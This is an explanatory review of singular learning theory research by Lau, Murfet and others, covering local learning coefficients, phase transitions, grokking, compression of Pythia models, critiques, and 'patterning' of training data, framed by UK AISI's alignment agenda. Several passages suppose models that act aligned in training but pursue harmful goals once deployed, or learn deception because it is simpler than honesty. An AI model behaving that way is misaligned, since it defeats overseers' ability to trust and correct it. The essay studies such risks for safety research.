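The paper's stated probability model has half the squared error in its exponent, but the losses used in the prediction are whole squared errors. With the half included, the formula would predict a transition near 1,300 data points, about twice the observed number. Most likely, the sampler used the whole squared error and the half is a mistake in the text, in which case the prediction still matches the observed number.

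### From the posterior to gradient descent

Gradient descent differs from Bayesian sampling. In the Bayesian experiment, the dataset size n grows and each n has its own posterior, whereas ordinary training keeps the dataset fixed and moves a single set of weights downhill in small, noisy steps.

Chen and colleagues argued that the two are nevertheless related because both depend on the critical points of the loss. The posterior concentrates around these points, and gradient descent slows near them, which produces plateaus in the loss. To test this, they trained networks on 1,000 data points, starting near a square so that the runs would pass through solutions with high loss. About a quarter of the 30 runs moved from one plateau to another, and every plateau matched a polygon in their catalogue.

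In the paper's main example, the network encodes three inputs, then four, then five. Its loss falls from about 0.153 to 0.104 to 0.069, while the separately tuned LLC estimates for these shapes rise from 4.1 to 5.8 to 7.7. Another 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior for n = 100, also generally showed lower loss with higher complexity. The estimates made during training used one fixed set of sampler settings and were sometimes negative for the most degenerate shapes, so only their order is informative.

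These results led to the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever training moves a network from one phase to another, there is some number of data points at which the posterior also shifts from the first phase to the second. Chen and colleagues presented this as a conjecture and said that the two kinds of transition need not be related. For instance, the phases might be far apart or separated by a high loss barrier.

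The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than the evidence for the polygons. The transition that sampling confirmed most clearly, from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared in training. Most of the transitions that did appear involve squares, whose LLCs are uncertain, and some of the predicted flips occur at small n, where the formula is least reliable. Chen and colleagues assumed that the LLC rises by 2 from square to pentagon and calculated a flip at about 380 data points. Using their own tuned estimate for the square would give a flip nearer 240. They considered their analysis of two other transitions inconclusive.

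The hypothesis is also fairly easy to satisfy, because the two phases only need to swap places in the ranking, even if a third phase has nearly all the probability. If the constants are equal, any move that lowers the loss and raises the LLC qualifies. Training usually lowers the loss anyway, so the test is mainly whether the LLC rises too.

Later work has tried to give the link a firmer basis. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models long training runs as diffusion through a porous landscape, with the learning coefficient describing the pores, and reports experiments that support the model. It leaves adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight, to future work. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* turns the antecedent hypothesis into predictions for agents that learn from rewards. But in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals,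 Lau and colleagues still contrasted the empirical findings on gradient descent with the mature theory for the Bayesian case.

### Grokking and falling complexity

Complexity seems to fall during grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly improves. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies this in small networks that learn addition modulo a prime p, using units that square their input. It describes grokking as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower LLC, though both have almost no training loss.

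Most of the paper's theory is about calculating these LLCs. A network with K hidden units has 3p weights per unit, but one direction per unit has no effect, because scaling down the outgoing weights can offset scaling up the incoming ones. For typical weights and K not too large, this gives λ = K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 7 and ten units, λ is 100, compared with 105 for a regular model with as many parameters. A solution that effectively uses only six units would have λ = 60, if it meets the same technical conditions.

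If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the free energy formula gives more posterior weight to the one with the lower LLC once n, the number of data points, is large enough. Only the constants in the formula could reverse this at smaller n, whereas the toy model trades accuracy against complexity. The formula also cannot explain the delay before generalisation, since n does not change during training. The paper therefore treats which solution the posterior favours separately from when gradient descent reaches it. It addresses the first question with formulas and the second only with experiments, in which the estimated LLC tracked the onset of generalisation and correlated with the severity of grokking.

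### Compression in language models

Einar Urdshals and colleagues extend the use of the LLC from toy networks to language models with billions of parameters. Lau and Urdshals are joint first authors. Lau developed the theory, and Urdshals, of Timaeus, led the experiments. The paper lists Lau's affiliation as UK AISI, with a government email address, which confirms the connection that the Alignment Forum post only suggested. UK AISI also funded the project.

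The theory extends the principle of minimum description length. According to this principle, the best model of a dataset gives the shortest total message when one first describes the model and then uses it to encode the data. Urdshals and colleagues proved that there is a code whose message is longer than the ideal by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a bounded term, where m is the multiplicity. The ideal is the code one would use if one knew the true distribution.

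The message can be this short because the sender does not have to specify the parameters exactly. With n data points, a model whose excess loss is about 1/n is good enough, and a more precise description would add more bits than it saved. The fraction of parameter space with loss this low shrinks like (1/n)^λ, so identifying that region takes a message of length about λ log n. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the model can represent the true distribution. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe theoretical weakness for language, although treating each long chunk of training text as one data point makes it more reasonable.

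They then give a less formal argument about quantisation, which saves memory by rounding weights to a limited set of values. They estimate that each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits if the loss may increase by ε. The argument compares the volume of a grid cell with the volume of the basin, but a cell with a small enough volume may still not fit inside the basin. Suppose the excess loss is x² and a second weight, y, has no effect. Then x needs ½ log₂(1/ε) bits and y needs none, so the formula gives the right average. But a grid with the same spacing for both weights must be fine enough for x, which uses unnecessary bits for y. The experiments used one grid for all weights, so the formula is a reason to make the comparison but doesn't guarantee the result.

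The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. Urdshals and colleagues tested models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. For each checkpoint, they estimated the LLC and found the smallest number of rounding levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. The number of levels increased with the LLC estimate, almost linearly over long stretches of training (R² of at least 0.98), though the fits left out some checkpoints. The formula predicts a linear relationship for bits, which are the logarithm of the number of levels, but the reported fits use the number of levels itself.

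Other kinds of compression gave less tidy results. Models with higher LLCs were mostly harder to compress by replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones, but this relationship flattened late in the training of the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight did more damage at higher LLCs, as expected, but noise of a fixed size had more complicated effects. The results for removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

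Urdshals and colleagues see compressibility as an independent check on LLC estimates, which is valuable because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. The main difficulty is that the LLC estimates and the required number of levels both rise during training. Plotting the number of levels against training steps gives similar curves, so this shared trend could explain the correlation. A stronger test would compare checkpoints with equal training time but different complexity.

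The estimates are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. The sampler used a strong pull towards the starting weights (γ = 300) and a low weight on the loss (nβ = 30). With these settings, a direction with a curvature below 10 contributes less than half of its proper share to the estimate. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates probably differ from the true values, and mainly compare checkpoints of the same model with the sampler settings held fixed.

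## What Lau's published work says about AI alignment

Lau has published very little about alignment itself. The main text is a list of research questions in learning theory, which is one of eleven areas in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*. It appeared under Lau's Alignment Forum account, probably around 1 August 2025, the date on a companion post, UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025). The full version on the project's website, UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, has no byline, and no page found so far lists all the authors. Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a programme of talks from late 2025, credits Lau, by then a researcher at UK AISI, with a "leading role" in the call for learning theory research. The research questions are therefore probably close to Lau's interests, but they are part of a UK AISI funding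 call, and the arguments in it are the institute's.

The Sydney programme also lists a question-and-answer session on 11 November 2025, chaired by Murfet, about how technical AI safety research looks from Lau's position at UK AISI. It links to recordings of some other sessions but not this one. On 20 November, Lau gave a talk on minimum description length, based on work from their doctoral thesis. Lau's Alignment Forum account shows one post and no comments. No interview, talk or comment found so far gives Lau's views on how dangerous AI is, how soon very capable systems will arrive, or how governments should regulate them.

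### The case for a theory of training

UK AISI starts from the idea that alignment can fail because learning fails. A model may reach a low training loss and still act unsafely elsewhere, perhaps because the inputs change, an attacker finds the worst possible prompt, or the reward measured the wrong thing.

Training data determine a model's behaviour only on the inputs they cover. Infinitely many functions agree on those inputs but differ on others, and the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data and other design choices influence which one the model learns. UK AISI calls this influence inductive bias. In the worst case, it favours a model that behaves exactly like an aligned one during training and pursues harmful goals once deployed.

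UK AISI concludes that a theory connecting training choices to these biases would let developers predict what kind of network training will produce and adjust training in time. For example, they might learn that a certain learning-rate schedule leads to harmful behaviour before they pay for the full training run.

The early steps of this argument are hard to dispute. Finite data don't fully determine how a network behaves, and "inductive bias" is the name for whatever determines the rest. The conclusion also assumes that a network with billions of weights has a few summary quantities that researchers can measure with little compute and that track the differences people care about. UK AISI treats the existence of such quantities as an open question, and the LLC is one candidate.

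Most of the agenda concerns other subjects, such as reward hacking, adversarial attacks and debate between AI systems, and only a few of its questions involve singular learning theory. One group of questions is about mapping the outcomes of training. Training the same architecture twice can produce one network that memorises and another that generalises, or one that uses tools harmlessly and another that develops deceptive tendencies. UK AISI asks which large-scale variables distinguish such outcomes, and suggests the training loss and the LLC. It also asks which training conditions lead to each outcome, whether developers can monitor the variables efficiently enough to intervene early, and whether a few interventions at critical moments would be enough.

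UK AISI also asks whether the LLC, measured during pretraining or fine-tuning, can predict sudden changes in a model's capability or honesty. No experiment in Lau's papers measures a model's honesty.

The last group of questions is about data. UK AISI asks whether researchers could build a "data distribution compiler", which would take a description of the desired model and produce training data to match. It knew of no earlier work on this.

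Learning theory might also help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. Proofs about debate often describe an equilibrium, in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy, and they apply only if training gets close enough to it. The standard convergence proofs assume a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of UK AISI suggests singular learning theory as one place to look for assurance that training will get close enough.

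Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, also wanted more experts in learning dynamics to work on safety. He told users of the proof assistant Lean this in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), where he mentioned Timaeus's work in algebraic geometry. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, and UK AISI selected 60 projects, some of them in learning theory, with £27 million available in total. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

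### Skalse's criticism and Murfet's reply

A theory that is supposed to steer inductive biases should be able to explain them. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argued that singular learning theory cannot explain why large networks generalise from relatively little data. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points will probably predict new points badly, but a network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 handwritten digits does well on new digits. Some supporters of the theory had suggested that the posterior favours solutions with a low λ, that a low λ corresponds to a simple function, and that simple functions generalise. Skalse objected that a low λ need not correspond to a simple function.

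Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials up to x⁴. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The constant function 1 is the simplest fit, but Skalse claimed that x⁴ has a lower λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

The example does not work as described. If the inputs are varied enough to distinguish the polynomials, the excess loss behaves like a sum of squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, whether it is a single parameter or a product, so λ is 5/2 for both the constant and x⁴. The logarithmic factor slightly favours the constant. With only the single data point, λ is 1/2 for every solution. But Skalse's general point still holds, because Furman and Lau's lookup table is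 not simple but has a lower λ than the identity function.

Skalse's broader argument does not depend on the polynomials. The functions a Bayesian learner favours depend on its prior and on how its parameters map to functions. Watanabe's theorems cover a huge range of priors and models, including ones that generalise badly from small datasets, so they cannot explain by themselves why neural networks do well. They also describe the limit of unlimited data, where good generalisation is unsurprising. Skalse's own explanation is that far more settings of a neural network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so training is likely to find a simple function.

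In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet separated the question of how models with so many parameters can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks actually do. Murfet thought the theory came close to answering how it is possible, but agreed that it was far from explaining why neural networks manage it on real data. It does offer a way to restate the problem. For a parameter drawn from the posterior, the expected error is about

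L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss at the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, is another of Watanabe's quantities. The task is then to explain why L₀, λ and ν are low for neural networks on natural data.

Skalse accepted this as a real, non-trivial reduction and said Murfet had stated the criticism perfectly. Skalse thought λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks, though the theory does not prove it. Both expected the theory to be more useful for understanding phase transitions. Murfet acknowledged that some people at the Berkeley conference had believed it solved the harder problem, and called Skalse's complaint about the messaging fair.

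This leaves a gap in the case for using the theory in alignment. UK AISI's argument is about which functions a network will learn, and Murfet agreed that the theory does not yet explain why networks learn the ones they do. Studying phase transitions may still help, because researchers can observe when a network changes without first explaining all of its biases.

### Doubts about finite data and gradient descent

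Dmitry Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's theorems but doubts that they apply to real networks. He argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the approximation can be badly wrong for a finite dataset, with errors that may grow exponentially with something like the number of parameters. Chen, Lau and colleagues confirmed the free energy formula in a toy model with only 18 parameters, so their result does little to answer his objection.

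Macé and Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, wrote that a theory of deep learning inspired by singular learning theory "is still lacking". They ran SGD on invented loss functions with one or two parameters. One had a line of minimum loss with a more degenerate point on it. When the loss curved upwards on either side of the line, SGD zigzagged along it to the point, where the posterior also concentrates. When they flattened the loss near the line to remove that curvature, SGD got stuck on the line, but the posterior still moved towards the point.

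The difference comes from the noise in SGD. In these models, the noise fades near a minimum in any direction where the loss has no curvature, so little noise remains to move the weights in that direction. Macé and Corlouer acknowledge that such landscapes are very different from those of real networks. Skalse, a critic of the theory, did not consider the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning a serious problem. Hennick and De Baerdemacker partly address this gap in *Almost Bayesian*. They find that plain SGD with reasonable settings eventually behaves like a rescaled posterior near a solution, if it settles down at all. This result is local, so it does not show which solution training will reach.

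### Complexity and safety

Even if the LLC measured complexity perfectly and the posterior predicted the results of training exactly, the LLC would not show whether a model is safe. Two networks can have the same LLC and behave differently on inputs outside the training data. If deceiving an overseer were simpler for a network than being honest, and fitted the training data equally well, the free energy formula would favour deception.

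Developers might still use sudden changes in the LLC during training to decide when to examine a model, then run other tests to find out what had changed. This would work only if harmful changes affected the LLC and harmless ones didn't cause too many false alarms. LLC estimates move a good deal in ordinary training, and nobody in this literature has yet shown that they can be used to identify the dangerous changes.

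### Patterning

The more recent work aims to shape networks as well as measure them. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment techniques work by changing the training data, which indirectly changes a network's internal structure and how it generalises. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) turned this idea into a method for choosing the data, an early attempt at the compiler that UK AISI had asked for.

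The method uses susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how much some average over the posterior, such as one that gives the LLC, changes when a training example gets slightly more weight. Wang and Murfet put these numbers in a matrix χ, with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each example. If dh is a small change in the weights of the examples, the measured quantities change by

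dμ = χ dh.

To steer a network, they choose the change dμ they want and use the pseudoinverse of χ to find the smallest suitable change in the data, dh. Some targets can't be reached by reweighting the available examples.

They first tried to control the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that helps a language model continue sequences it has already seen in the text. If "the cat" appeared earlier, the circuit helps predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. They used a two-layer transformer with about three million parameters and used susceptibilities to identify the relevant tokens. They gave those tokens zero, one, two or four times their normal weight and trained four models at each setting. With zero weight, the circuit almost never formed. With two or four times the weight, it formed earlier and more strongly. Models trained with the normal weight usually had one induction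 head, while those with quadruple weight often had three.

Unsurprisingly, a model fails to learn repetition when its training ignores repeated phrases. The result does show that susceptibilities can identify the right tokens, but Wang and Murfet knew which pattern to look for because earlier work had already linked this pattern in the susceptibilities to the circuit.

The second experiment is closer to the problem of alignment, because two rules fit the training data. Small transformers had to decide whether a sequence of parentheses was correctly nested. Wang and Murfet left out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order, such as "))((". A model could then get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting each kind of parenthesis. Testing a model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a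 model that counts will accept them.

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and looked for examples that affected the LLC of one rule more than the other. They generated more examples of two kinds, all of which both rules reject. "Almost nested" sequences are valid except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end, and "almost equal" sequences have nearly equal counts. The researchers then trained 100 new models on each dataset.

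| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, and further for nesting | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" data worked as predicted, and all 100 models learned to count. Wang and Murfet designed the "almost equal" data to make counting more complex. It did move models towards nesting, but by making nesting simpler. They suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a method based on infinitesimal changes. The method was much better at producing counting, which most models learned anyway, than at producing nesting, the rule that generalises correctly.

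Still, Wang and Murfet changed how the models generalised by using only examples on which the two rules agree. That could be valuable in alignment, where developers may be unable to write training examples that separate an honest model from a deceptive one. But Wang and Murfet had trained models that followed each rule, and used the omitted sequences to tell them apart. A developer worried about a hidden goal might have no example of a model with that goal and no reliable test for it.

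Patterning also requires someone to choose the target. Resolution, Murfet's new organisation, compares the theory in its founding announcement to a way of finding the "knobs", meaning when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour most. It does not expect the theory to provide the settings, meaning what the behaviour should be. Resolution hopes to get those from scalable oversight, which needs learning theory to show whether training can reach the safe equilibria in its proofs. Resolution plans to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves, and to bring alignment practice as close to those assumptions as it can.
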